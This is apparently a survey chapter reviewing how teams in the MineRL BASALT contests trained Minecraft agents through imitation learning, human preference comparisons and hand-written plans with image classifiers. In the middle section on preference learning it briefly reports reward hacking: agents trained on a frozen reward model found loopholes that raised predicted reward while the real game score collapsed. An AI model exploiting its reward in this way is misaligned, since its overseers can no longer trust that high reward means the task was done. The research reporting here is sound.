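IQ-Learn did far better than GAIL in its original tests. Garg and colleagues used it to train a simulated humanoid that scored 5,227 after a single demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. On three Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched or came near the demonstrators after about 300,000 steps, while GAIL still played almost at random after a million. GAIL's poor Atari results fit KAIROS's experience with it on images. But the tests included Hopper and Breakout, where an agent can do well while learning little about the goal.

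On Hopper, the inferred reward correlated at 0.99 with the true one. This shows that the penalty can pick out a good candidate, but not that it will do so on another task. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewards depend on how the environment works, so an agent can't simply reuse them in a different one, which removes much of the appeal of inferring a goal.

Results from 2025 are less one-sided. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) argue that IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularisation because its objective can be hard to optimise, as small changes in $Q$ may abruptly change the objective's slope. Their alternative did about as well as IQ-Learn on three small control tasks, and better than cloning. They also built an artificial environment with simple rules, in which cloning struggled to imitate a demonstrator with a complicated policy. They expect cloning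 to do better than their method when the environment is more complicated than the demonstrator's policy. Minecraft and its players are both complicated, so it is unclear which method would do better in BASALT.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) found that behavioral cloning performed poorly when demonstrations were few, but that IQ-Learn was unstable in training. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) write that IQ-Learn and similar methods have had mixed results, and that descendants of GAIL often do as well or better.

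All these comparisons use tasks with a built-in score, and in several the demonstrator was a trained program, whose behaviour fits the theory's assumptions much better than a human player's does. On present evidence, a team with few demonstrations and a simulator to practise in has reason to try IQ-Learn, but it should first add memory to its behavioural-cloning agent.

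## Did comparisons between attempts help?

Nothing in the BASALT results suggests that comparisons helped. No top-three entry in either year relied on a reward model learned from real human comparisons, and the two teams known to have tried one in 2022 both scored slightly below the behavioral cloning baseline. This is puzzling because researchers had used the method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and it later became a standard way to train language models.

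In principle, comparisons provide much of the information that demonstrations lack. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and demonstrations don't show the clumsy attempts that an agent makes but a person wouldn't. Someone who compares two waterfalls that the agent built is judging the behaviour that needs to improve.

### How clips become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. It trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, by repeating five steps:

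1. The policy acts in the environment while the computer records it.
2. The computer picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the computer discards the pair.
4. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and the new policy produces new clips.

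The reward model predicts a reward for every step in each clip, and these rewards add up to the clip's total, $R_1$ or $R_2$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the totals into $\hat P$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers,

$$L = -\mu \log \hat P - (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P),$$

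where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called them equal.

Suppose the reward model predicts a total reward of 1.2 for a clip in which the agent empties its bucket over a ledge and 0.2 for one in which it walks through grass. The difference is 1, so $\hat P$ is about 0.73. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they prefer the second, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Training widens the difference if the person agrees with the prediction and narrows it if they don't. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

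People sometimes press the wrong key, and without a safeguard one slip could produce a large loss, such as 10 when the totals are 10 apart. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

Comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so they still leave the reward at each step undetermined. In a clip of 34 Minecraft frames, a total reward of 1.2 could come entirely from the moment the agent pours from its bucket, or from about 0.035 in every frame for standing on a ledge. An agent could collect the ledge reward without using its bucket. Distinguishing the two would require further comparisons, including some of an agent idling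 on a ledge.

### Backflips from an hour of answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true reward hidden from the agent. They blacked out the score and removed the signals that mark the end of an attempt, because those signals can reveal the goal, as they do in Breakout and Hopper. Contractors received a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer.

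On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. The Atari results, from 5,500 answers per game, were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the score. An untrained agent seldom overtakes another car by chance, but the contractors gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

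The researchers then tried behaviour for which they had no reward function. They used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, the one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright, which took less than an hour. This is the best early evidence that comparisons can replace a reward nobody knows how to write. But a backflip is a much easier case than a waterfall. It fits into one clip, almost everyone would agree on whether it happened, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

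The timing of the comparisons mattered a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy behaved oddly as it maximized that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same rally over and over. BASALT's rules suited this finding because they set aside ten hours for people to give feedback during training.

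### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use until the agent does something worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the policy to imitate human demonstrations, then improved it with a reward model. They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the game score, and in some runs people made them.

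Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outscored the human demonstrator in two. Demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, comparisons alone produced no progress. In most pairs of clips from those games, neither clip contains a reward, so even a perfect judge can only call them equal.

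Human answers gave clearly worse results than the program's in three games. About 5 to 10 per cent of the human answers were mistakes, but well-meant answers also did harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues could diagnose these problems because they had the true score to check against. No such score exists for a task like building a waterfall.

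The researchers also tested what happens when people stop comparing attempts. They took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. When people gave feedback throughout training, the annotator could rate such behavior lower once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

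In some of this paper's runs, the program paired clips from the agent's first attempts with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. This provided as many as 1,000 labels on top of the 6,800. The extra labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore and hurt in Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy.

### NotYourRL's rules

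The team NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, built on Ibarz and colleagues' method. It first trained a network to estimate the value of each action, using an imitation loss that pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action above those for the alternatives. It then cycled through labelling clips, training the reward model on the labels, training the value network on the predicted rewards, and recording new attempts.

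The team had planned to use human judgements but ran out of time, so it labelled the clips by rule. Shah and colleagues list three rules:

- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats one from earlier, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

On all four tasks, the reward model predicted these labels with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted the network trained by imitation alone. That network scored 0.44 on caves, 0.13 on waterfalls, 1.59 on pens and 0.03 on houses. The organisers gave the team a prize for the most creative research.

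In Ibarz and colleagues' analysis, a poor result can come from a reward model that doesn't fit the answers, wrong answers, a reward that differs from the real goal, or an agent that fails to maximise the reward it is given. The accuracy figure makes the first cause unlikely. Shah and colleagues suspect that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task, and they expect that real human answers would have helped, but the team did not test this.

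A simple calculation shows that the suspicion is at least reasonable. Suppose each rule supplied a third of the pairs. (The actual mix is unknown.) A reward model could recognise human play by its smooth, purposeful camera movements and random play by its jitter, and so get every pair under the first two rules right. If it merely guessed on the third, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 83\%.$$

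Such a model would pass the 80 per cent mark without learning anything about caves, waterfalls, pens or houses. An agent trained on it would learn to move like a person, which it had already learned in the imitation step.

The third rule contains some information about the task, because the last seconds of a human waterfall attempt usually show a waterfall. But when applied to the agent's attempts, it also favours whatever the agent is doing when time runs out. None of the rules compares the quality of the agent's waterfalls. Under the first rule, a clip of the agent pouring water off a perfect cliff would rank below a clip of a person walking towards one. Ibarz and colleagues had also used the first rule, but only to supplement thousands of real comparisons.

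One later paper, *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea on a simpler Minecraft task, collecting up to four logs from trees. It used the rule that demonstrations beat agent clips, with 25 demonstrations, and the agent always started from the same spot. In its best attempts the agent collected all four logs, as people did. On average it collected two and a half times as many as an agent trained on the true reward without demonstrations. The demonstrations were also part of the agent's training data, though, so the reward model can't explain all of the improvement. A cruder method, which gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step by the agent 0, collected 14 per cent more logs on average than DIP-RL, although its best attempts collected slightly fewer. Rule-made comparisons can evidently support learning when the task is simple, but in this test they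 had no clear overall advantage over the crude labels.

### Two attempts with real preferences

In 2022 the organisers asked for exactly this kind of work. They renamed the contest to emphasise fine-tuning from human feedback, and VPT gave every team an agent that could already move around. The KAIROS team, which had won in 2021 with labelled images and hand-written plans, switched to a new algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). During training, people compared videos of the agent's attempts, and a reward model attached to the VPT network learned from their answers. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the training loss combines four terms:

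- An IQ-Learn term, which raises the estimated value of what the demonstrators did.
- A reinforcement learning term, which fits the same value estimates to the reward learned from comparisons.
- A behavioural cloning term, which penalises the policy for giving the demonstrators' actions a low probability.
- A Kullback-Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved since the previous round of training and penalises large changes.

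In theory, this approach addresses several of the weaknesses described so far. The agent learns from demonstrations first, and its own play then takes it into situations the demonstrators never met, where people can correct it.

The team KABasalt aimed for a similar design, starting with imitation and then using a reward model trained on human preferences. Much of its effort went into connecting VPT to two existing software libraries whose interfaces didn't match. Milani and colleagues describe this integration as the team's main contribution and say the team was still developing its solution after the contest. KABasalt's score is therefore weak evidence about whether comparisons helped.

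| Score in 2022 | KAIROS | KABasalt | Cloned VPT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.35 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Waterfall | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Animal pen | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| House | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| Average | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.32 |

The differences in the averages are too small to show that the extra components made the agents worse, but they don't show an improvement either. KAIROS fell from first place to ninth of eleven. Ryu and colleagues checked the recordings for completed tasks and found that the KAIROS agent had reached a cave in 27 per cent of worlds, the same rate as the baseline, and had completed none of the other tasks.

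Both teams nevertheless won research prizes, which advisers awarded for ideas rather than scores. Milani and colleagues cite KAIROS as an example of the tension in running such a contest, because the team followed the organisers' intention closely and lost to entries that didn't.

### Why did no comparison-trained agent win?

Lack of time is part of the explanation. NotYourRL replaced human feedback with rules because of the deadline, and KABasalt spent much of the contest on software. Copying demonstrations needs one training run on a fixed dataset, but a team that uses comparisons has to get a game, a policy, a reward model and a stream of human answers working together. Mistakes in any of these can produce the same visible failure.

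Limited computing power is a less obvious explanation than it seems. The organisers allowed four days on one K80 graphics card and ten hours of human feedback, or one day of computing and two and a half hours of feedback per task. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent on the same model of card in about a day, with about five hours of human answers. They estimated the cost at $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. But their networks were tiny compared with VPT, and their agents played for 50 million steps. That would take 29 days at Minecraft's normal speed, so a team would have had to run many copies of the game at once or learn from far less play.

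The large action space made this worse. Novoseller and colleagues, who included members of the 2022 KAIROS team, write that the baseline's controls allowed 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements, too many to learn with their data. For the tree-chopping task, they cut these to 24 button combinations and 9 camera movements. Such a cut would be harder for the house task, which needs most of the controls.

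An hour of comparisons would also have been less informative than it is in Atari. At Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 answers an hour, two and a half hours yield about 1,900 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The average human waterfall attempt lasts 84 seconds and involves perhaps one pour. If the agent poured that often, a random clip would have a 2 per cent chance of including the moment, and only about 75 of the 1,900 pairs would show any pouring. The judge would spend the rest of the time choosing between clips of walking, climbing and looking around. Showing whole attempts one after the other would avoid this problem but leave time for only about 54 comparisons.

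The agents did not pour water very often, and the cloned VPT baseline didn't complete a single waterfall in the worlds Ryu and colleagues checked. Novoseller and colleagues note that early comparisons are often between two poor attempts. The 2021 contest supports this, since judges called 80 per cent of the matches a draw even though they were watching finished agents. A draw trains the reward model to give two clips the same total reward, but a model that gives every clip the same reward fits every draw perfectly.

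This last explanation also fits the success of the method in language models. There, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) summarises it, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty holds it to its old behaviour. The penalty makes sense only if the old behaviour is worth keeping. A pretrained language model already writes passable answers, so two samples usually differ in ways a reader cares about. Generating another answer is also cheap, and the reader judges all of it rather than a two-second fragment.

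VPT was supposed to give Minecraft agents the same kind of start, and it did so for moving around but not for the decisive actions on which three of the four tasks depend. Ibarz and colleagues' results suggest that demonstrations can make up for this kind of weakness, and BASALT's teams had thousands of them, so poor early attempts would not necessarily have made comparisons useless. We can't tell from the contest whether comparisons helped, because PIQL is the only entry described here that combined real comparisons with a working training loop, and the judges scored only the complete agent, not a version without the preference term.

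### Robots and games since the contests

More recent work keeps the basic procedure but changes how the policy learns from it. *FDPP* (2025) starts with a robot policy that can already do its task and fine-tunes it on a reward learned from preferences, with a KL penalty so that it doesn't lose the original skill, which is essentially how language models are fine-tuned on human preferences. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides theory for the order that Ibarz and colleagues used, with demonstrations first and comparisons during training. Its analysis assumes a known way to summarise each trajectory as a list of features, and nobody has such a list for a task like making a beautiful waterfall.

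*Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) is the closest to BASALT, since it improves a Minecraft agent using pairs of better and worse attempts. The agent takes a goal, encoded as a list of numbers, as part of its input. The method adjusts only those numbers, not the policy, then collects new attempts and repeats. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole policy instead, it got better in familiar settings but often worse in new ones, because it memorised details of the worlds in the small set of preferences. If the same thing happens with BASALT's tasks, a team that fine-tuned all of VPT on a few hours of answers would have risked making it worse in new settings. But adjusting the goal can only produce behaviour the policy is already capable of.

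Some experiments avoid the shortage of human answers. For its tests on simulated robots, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure with 100,000 comparisons sampled from 500 recorded attempts. A person answering 750 an hour would need 133 hours. The recordings also came from agents that were learning from the true signal, so they included good attempts. Both the number of comparisons and the source of the recordings were far from what a BASALT team had. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes a wider shift from human judges to learned or simulated ones. People still compare finished policies directly to rank them, much as in BASALT.

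The strongest recent evidence comes from real robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that "which attempt is better overall?" is often the wrong question to ask. When a robot puts toast on a plate, it may use its gripper fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Annotators struggle to choose between the two, so their answers are noisy. The researchers instead let people name their own criteria, such as speed, care or hygiene, and compare the attempts on each. A single reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and scores an attempt on it.

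They also avoided ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs too many attempts for a real robot. Their policy learns to predict the actions in recorded attempts, given each attempt's score on every criterion. To get good behaviour, the user then sets those scores high. People compare the robot's new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

On four real tasks, including folding shorts and laying a table, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials of each method on each task. Each answer about a named criterion took about half as long as an overall preference, because the annotator watched a pair once and judged it several times. For the toast task, the annotator gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs under 41 labels. The criteria changed as the robot improved. For the shorts, the annotator first asked whether each fold happened at all, and later whether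 there were wrinkles.

The advantage of comparing attempts on separate criteria, rather than overall, was less clear in simulation. On a task of putting two objects into the right containers in the right order, cloning succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts and a method trained on success or failure in 17 per cent. Methods trained on overall preferences succeeded in 73 to 79 per cent and the one trained on separate criteria in 84 per cent, with a standard error of 9 points. Most of the gain came from using comparisons at all. How the policy used the reward mattered just as much. When Torne and colleagues gave the same multi-criteria reward model to a different training method, which averaged the scores and imitated the better attempts more strongly, success fell to 18 per cent. An agent can therefore perform poorly even with a good reward model, which is a second possible explanation for NotYourRL's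 disappointing result.

These robot tasks are all shorter and less open-ended than building a house in Minecraft, and they all began with demonstrations that gave people something to choose between. But the toast problem also arises in the waterfall task, where one agent may pick the better cliff and another take the better picture. The 2022 judges made comparisons of the same kind when they answered separate questions about location, picture and efficiency, and their answers are in BASALT's public dataset.

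## Why did labelled images and hand-written plans win both years?

The winning teams, KAIROS in 2021 and GoUp in 2022, both wrote the order of the steps into their programs by hand, though the details of their designs differed. Their agents had to learn only how to walk around and how to recognise a few things, such as a hilltop or a cow. Both teams owed much of their lead to the waterfall task.

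### The parts of the KAIROS agent

The KAIROS agent runs on a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states. Each state has its own behaviour and a condition for moving on to the next. Other parts of the program identify what is in view for the state machine, estimate where the agent is, and move the agent.

Goecks and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise what is in view, using their 81,888 labelled frames from the organisers' demonstrations. A single key press could label a frame and bring up the next one. Because the images measured only 64 by 64 pixels, the team used 13 tags that described the whole frame rather than the position of things in it. The tag "at_the_top" made up 3.97 per cent of the labels, or about 3,250, and "inside_cave" made up 1.29 per cent, or about 1,060. The team oversampled the rarer tags during training.

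The rules hid the agent's position, so the team estimated it from the agent's own actions. A Minecraft player walks 4.317 metres a second, which is 0.216 metres per frame at 20 frames a second. Sprinting covers 0.281 metres per frame, and sprinting while jumping covers 0.356. If the agent faces in direction $\theta$ and moves a distance $d$, its estimated position changes by

$$\Delta x = d\cos\theta, \qquad \Delta y = d\sin\theta,$$

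where $\theta$ is the sum of all the turns it has made. The agent can then mark on a map where it saw animals and return to them later. But the team found no reliable way to detect when the agent was stuck. If it pushes against a wall for five seconds, its position on the map moves by nearly 22 metres.

The team trained a separate navigation policy for each task to imitate the demonstrations. The team first masked out every action unrelated to movement, so the policy never had to learn when to pour water or end an attempt. Whenever the agent was swimming, a hand-written routine took over and got it out of the water.

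### One waterfall, state by state

An attempt at the waterfall task goes through five states:

1. The navigation policy walks the agent through the mountains until the classifier reports that it is at the top of one.
2. A script places extra blocks to give the waterfall more height.
3. The agent looks down, takes out the water bucket and empties it.
4. The agent keeps walking forwards, away from the waterfall.
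5. The agent turns round and throws the snowball, which takes the photograph.

In this sequence, the classifier determines only when the search ends. The agent then follows a script and takes its picture without checking the view. The extra blocks are the closest the plan comes to defining beauty. They rely on the same crude idea as a reward for height, but with much less risk. The agent isn't being trained to find the easiest way to gain height, so the worst likely result is a tall waterfall in a dull place.

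The plans for the other tasks have the same form. The agent throws its snowball once the classifier detects that it is inside a cave. To build a pen or a house, it looks for open ground and then repeats a human builder's recorded actions. After building the pen, it uses its map to find the nearest animal, holds out food and tries to lead the animal back.

### Taking the agent apart

Goecks and colleagues compared their full agent, the "hybrid", with three alternatives. The "engineered" agent replaced the cloned navigation policy with random movement, another agent was trained only by behavioural cloning, and the "human" entries were recordings from the organisers' dataset. Seven people compared pairs of videos 268 times, judging which agent did the task better, which was faster and which seemed more human. The table gives the TrueSkill ratings for which agent did the task better, with one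 standard deviation.

| Task | Cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 1.2 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 26.5 ± 1.4 | 24.4 ± 1.6 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 ± 1.9 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 26.5 ± 1.5 | 33.9 ± 1.7 |
| House | 19.8 ± 1.9 | 25.8 ± 1.7 | 23.8 ± 1.6 | 39.1 ± 2.5 |
| All tasks | 20.3 ± 1.8 | 24.2 ± 1.5 | 25.5 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 1.9 |

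The hybrid clearly beat cloning overall, but its lead over the engineered agent is much less certain. The uncertainties in the bottom row are the averages of those above them. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of each overall rating is about half as large. Even then, the hybrid's 1.3-point lead is little more than one standard deviation of the difference. The engineered agent did better on the house-building task, also by about one standard deviation.

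The hybrid also beat the human players on the waterfall, again by about one standard deviation. Judges preferred it in 70 per cent of direct comparisons, but each pair of agents was compared only about eleven times per task. Goecks and colleagues suggest that the players were not always able or willing to do the task as described. The players also spent longer looking for a good spot, and the judges rated them much slower than the hybrid. So the result doesn't mean that the agent made better waterfalls than a person who is trying to. In 2022, the two expert players scored 2.42 and 1.94 on this task, well above GoUp's 1.21.

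Judges also found the hybrid more human-like than the cloned agent, which had learned only from people. Goecks and colleagues attributed this to the hybrid's routine for getting out of water, since an agent stuck in a river doesn't look human even if it learned to move by copying people. In the contest itself, KAIROS won the separate prize for the most human-like behaviour.

According to the paper, the engineered agent in this comparison kept the classifier and all the scripts and lacked only the cloned walking behaviour. Nobody tested the scripts without the labels, or the labels with learned behaviour in place of the scripts, so we can't tell from the results how much the labels and the scripts each contributed.

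### GoUp's detectors and building scripts

GoUp's members noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. They wrote code for whatever they could describe precisely and used machine learning for the rest. For walking, they fine-tuned VPT on the organisers' cave demonstrations. To find the targets, they labelled images from the demonstration videos by hand, as Milani and colleagues report in their retrospective.

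| Target | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 | "Cave" or "Hole" |
| Animals | 4,000 | The kind of animal |
| Flat ground | 10,000 | 5,000 flat, 5,000 not |
| Mountain top | 1,750 | 250 at the top, 1,500 not |

That makes 25,750 images, less than a third of KAIROS's total. GoUp also had more detailed images, since the 2022 frames in Milani and colleagues' dataset are 640 by 360 pixels, which is 56 times as many pixels as KAIROS had in 2021. This made it practical to use an object detector, a network that also marks where an animal or cave is in the picture.

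GoUp's scripts checked the agent's surroundings more often than KAIROS's did. When the classifier identified flat ground, the agent took a few actions and compared the images from before and after to check whether the ground was flat. If it wasn't, the agent tried digging or placing blocks, and if that failed, it moved on. To build a house, the program identified the current stage from the image and ran the script for the next pillar, wall or door. It also used straight lines in the image to correct the direction the agent was facing.

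GoUp's average of 0.73 came mainly from waterfalls (1.21) and houses (1.11). (The retrospective's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the four scores in its table add up to 2.91.) The house score stands out because the next best program scored 0.04 and KAIROS's plan had made little progress on houses in 2021. A plausible reason for KAIROS's difficulty is that it replayed a person's building actions without correcting for errors. If the agent starts at a slight angle or bumps into a block, every later action lands in the wrong place. GoUp's program could correct at least some of these errors.

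Ryu and colleagues found a finished house in 91 per cent of GoUp's recordings, but they call the scripts brittle. On the waterfall task, for example, the agent could place its water, end up underwater and freeze.

### Why it helped to write down the steps

A cloned agent has to learn both how and when to pour water, and the 2021 demonstrations contained few examples of either. KAIROS's plan replaces this problem with a much easier one, recognising a mountain top, for which the team had about 3,250 labels. A player pours only once but spends many frames on high ground, and each of those frames can serve as an example. Many of them look alike, so they are less useful than 3,250 separate scenes would be, but they still vary far more than the moments of pouring.

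The state machine also acts as a memory. Once the agent has emptied its bucket, it is in the state for walking away, whatever is on the screen. Obsidian needed a recurrent network to learn anything similar, and voggite's triggers only made some later actions more or less likely.

These advantages matter most when a task has distinct stages, which fits the results. In the cave task, where the agent mainly has to keep exploring, KAIROS scored −0.23 in the contest, and its hybrid did not beat cloning by more than the margin of error. GoUp lost the cave task to UniTeam, which only copied demonstrations. Building an animal pen has several stages, but both winners did only moderately well at it, perhaps because someone writing a script can't predict where an animal will wander.

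A weakness of hand-written plans is that one false alarm can trigger a step the agent can't undo. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a cave in one frame in a thousand. If these errors were independent, the agent would end 55 per cent of its searches by mistake within 40 seconds. Errors cluster in similar frames, so the true figure would be lower. Shah and colleagues say that the KAIROS agent threw its snowball only when the classifier was confident, and GoUp's test of the ground serves a similar purpose.

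The contest's limits also suited this approach. The teams labelled their images before training, so labelling time didn't count towards the ten hours allowed for online feedback. At one second per frame, labelling 81,888 frames would take nearly 23 hours. A list of labels for the organisers' own frames would also fit easily within the 30 MB limit on extra data, and the rules didn't limit the time people spent writing scripts.

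### The cost of a new task

Programming time is the main expense, and it took KAIROS months where Obsidian needed weeks.

Some labels can serve more than one task. KAIROS chose its labels with this in mind, and "has_open_space" helps to place both pens and houses. The scripts are much harder to reuse. If the organisers had added a fifth task, such as building a bridge over a river, the label "danger_ahead", which marks large bodies of water, could have helped to find the river. But somebody would still have had to write a script for the bridge and change the rule that gets the agent out of the water. Even a small change to an old task can break a script. In 2022 the agent had no snowball and ended an attempt by pressing Escape, so a script that finished by throwing a snowball would no longer have worked.

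Goecks and colleagues recommend their approach when human experts understand the parts of a task and feedback data is limited. These conditions hold for making a waterfall in Minecraft but not for the shopping assistant in the organisers' example, because nobody can write a plan for every order the assistant ought to question.

Neither winner solved the part of the waterfall task that is hard to specify, which is choosing a view people like. Judges still marked GoUp's agent down for its location and photograph. The team's plan covered the part of the task that is easy to describe, and more scripting of the same kind would not teach the agent to choose a better view.

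### Is this learning from human feedback?

The organisers' *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) defines feedback broadly, as any information about what the designer intends, whether or not it responds to something the agent did. Goecks and colleagues also describe their labels as additional human feedback, but class the state machine and the scripts as knowledge engineering.

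The winning agents fit this definition awkwardly. Most of the information about what people wanted was in the scripts, which fixed the order of the steps and had the agent raise the waterfall before pouring. The agents ran these scripts rather than learning from them. They did learn from the labels, but most labels don't show what anyone wants. A hilltop gets the same label whether the goal is to build a waterfall or to avoid falling off. A tag such as "inside_cave" comes closer, because being inside a cave is the goal of one of the tasks. Only the cloned walking was plainly learned from human feedback, and in KAIROS's test, replacing it with random movement made no clear difference.

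Before the first contest, a critic argued in the online discussion of *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback* that hand-written rules might work on tasks this simple but would not scale to harder ones. The critic wrote that it would be more interesting if designers did not know the task in advance. The organisers replied that designers of real systems do know the task in advance. They had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy for hand-written rules. They predicted that such rules would fail on the rest unless a team put in so much work that learning from demonstrations would have been faster.

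That prediction held up reasonably well in 2021, when KAIROS won only narrowly and after much more work than Obsidian. The prediction did worse in 2022, when GoUp scored 0.73 and the best learned agent 0.13. Nobody has published how long GoUp's work took, so a team might have been able to build an equally good learning agent in the same time, but none did. The prediction also concerned hand-written rules in general, whereas both winners used trained networks to recognise images. In the same discussion, the organisers ruled out training such networks on pictures generated by the game engine, which is one reason people had to label the images themselves.

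### A ranking that missed the contest's aim

The organisers wanted research on general methods, and explained in their proposal that they chose four tasks, all counting towards the final score, in the hope of discouraging "task-specific hard-coding". Yet AIcrowd's rules allowed any method, including hand-written plans, and four tasks turned out to be too few to discourage teams from using them. KAIROS wrote a plan for each task.

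The judges compared how well the agents did the tasks, and GoUp's agent did them best. Neither winner cheated or exploited a flaw in the judging. But the organisers cared about methods, which the ranking didn't measure. Milani and colleagues write that contests in reinforcement and imitation learning usually leave some way to rank highly without following the organisers' intent. The MineRL Diamond contests used strict rules to try to prevent this, which led to extra checking and constant questions about what was allowed.

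BASALT awarded prizes for ideas separately from the ranking. In 2022, five advisers each read descriptions of the methods, watched videos of the agents and chose one team for a $1,000 research prize. They could look at the scores but generally preferred elegant and ambitious approaches. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each, KAIROS, which by then was using comparisons, received one, and GoUp received none. First place in the ranking was worth $7,000, more than all the research prizes together, so a team that cared about money still had good reason to write scripts.

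The organisers in effect treated good research as a fuzzy task, which people could recognise without a rule to define it. But an adviser can judge only whether an idea is promising, not whether it works. The critic's suggestion of an unannounced task would have tested whether ideas work more directly, since nobody can write a plan for a task they haven't seen. The organisers objected that real designers know their tasks. That is a good reason to let teams use what they know, but a weaker reason to rank them only on tasks announced in advance, since the aim was to find methods that transfer to new problems.

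Milani and colleagues recommend the smaller change of giving teams several different baselines as working examples of what the organisers hope to see. A team like KABasalt could then have spent less of the contest on software.

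## Can people simply tell the agent what they want?

People can now tell a Minecraft agent to do a short, concrete task, such as chopping down a tree, and it will often succeed. This has not yet worked for most of BASALT's tasks.

People can use language at three points in the process. It can define the task for the people who build and judge the agent. It can be part of the training signal, for example when a judge explains a verdict. It can also instruct a finished agent, which then has to act on the words without further training. BASALT's English descriptions were used only to define the task.

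### Descriptions that only people read

According to AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* (2021), competitors and judges received the same description of each task. The rules also let teams train agents on language, because their training code could ask contractors for any kind of feedback through an English-language interface. AIcrowd suggested that a person might watch an agent's attempt, find a good spot and tell the agent "you should have made a waterfall at this point".

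None of the prizewinning entries described in the two retrospectives let people tell the agent what they wanted. In their account of the KAIROS agent, Goecks and colleagues list goals defined in language as one kind of human feedback, but they didn't use it. Their classifier treated the image tag "at_the_top" as one of thirteen outputs and would have learned the same thing if the team had called it "label 7". UniTeam's search agent didn't read descriptions either. Malato and colleagues give it a new task by changing the demonstrations it searches.

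The task descriptions show how much a sentence can leave out. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues asked for a pen holding a pair of animals that could breed. By 2022, the description, which Milani and colleagues reproduce, also named five permitted species and allowed the agent to kill animals of another kind that had got in by accident. The organisers added no such clarifications to the waterfall description and left the judges to decide what counted as "beautiful".

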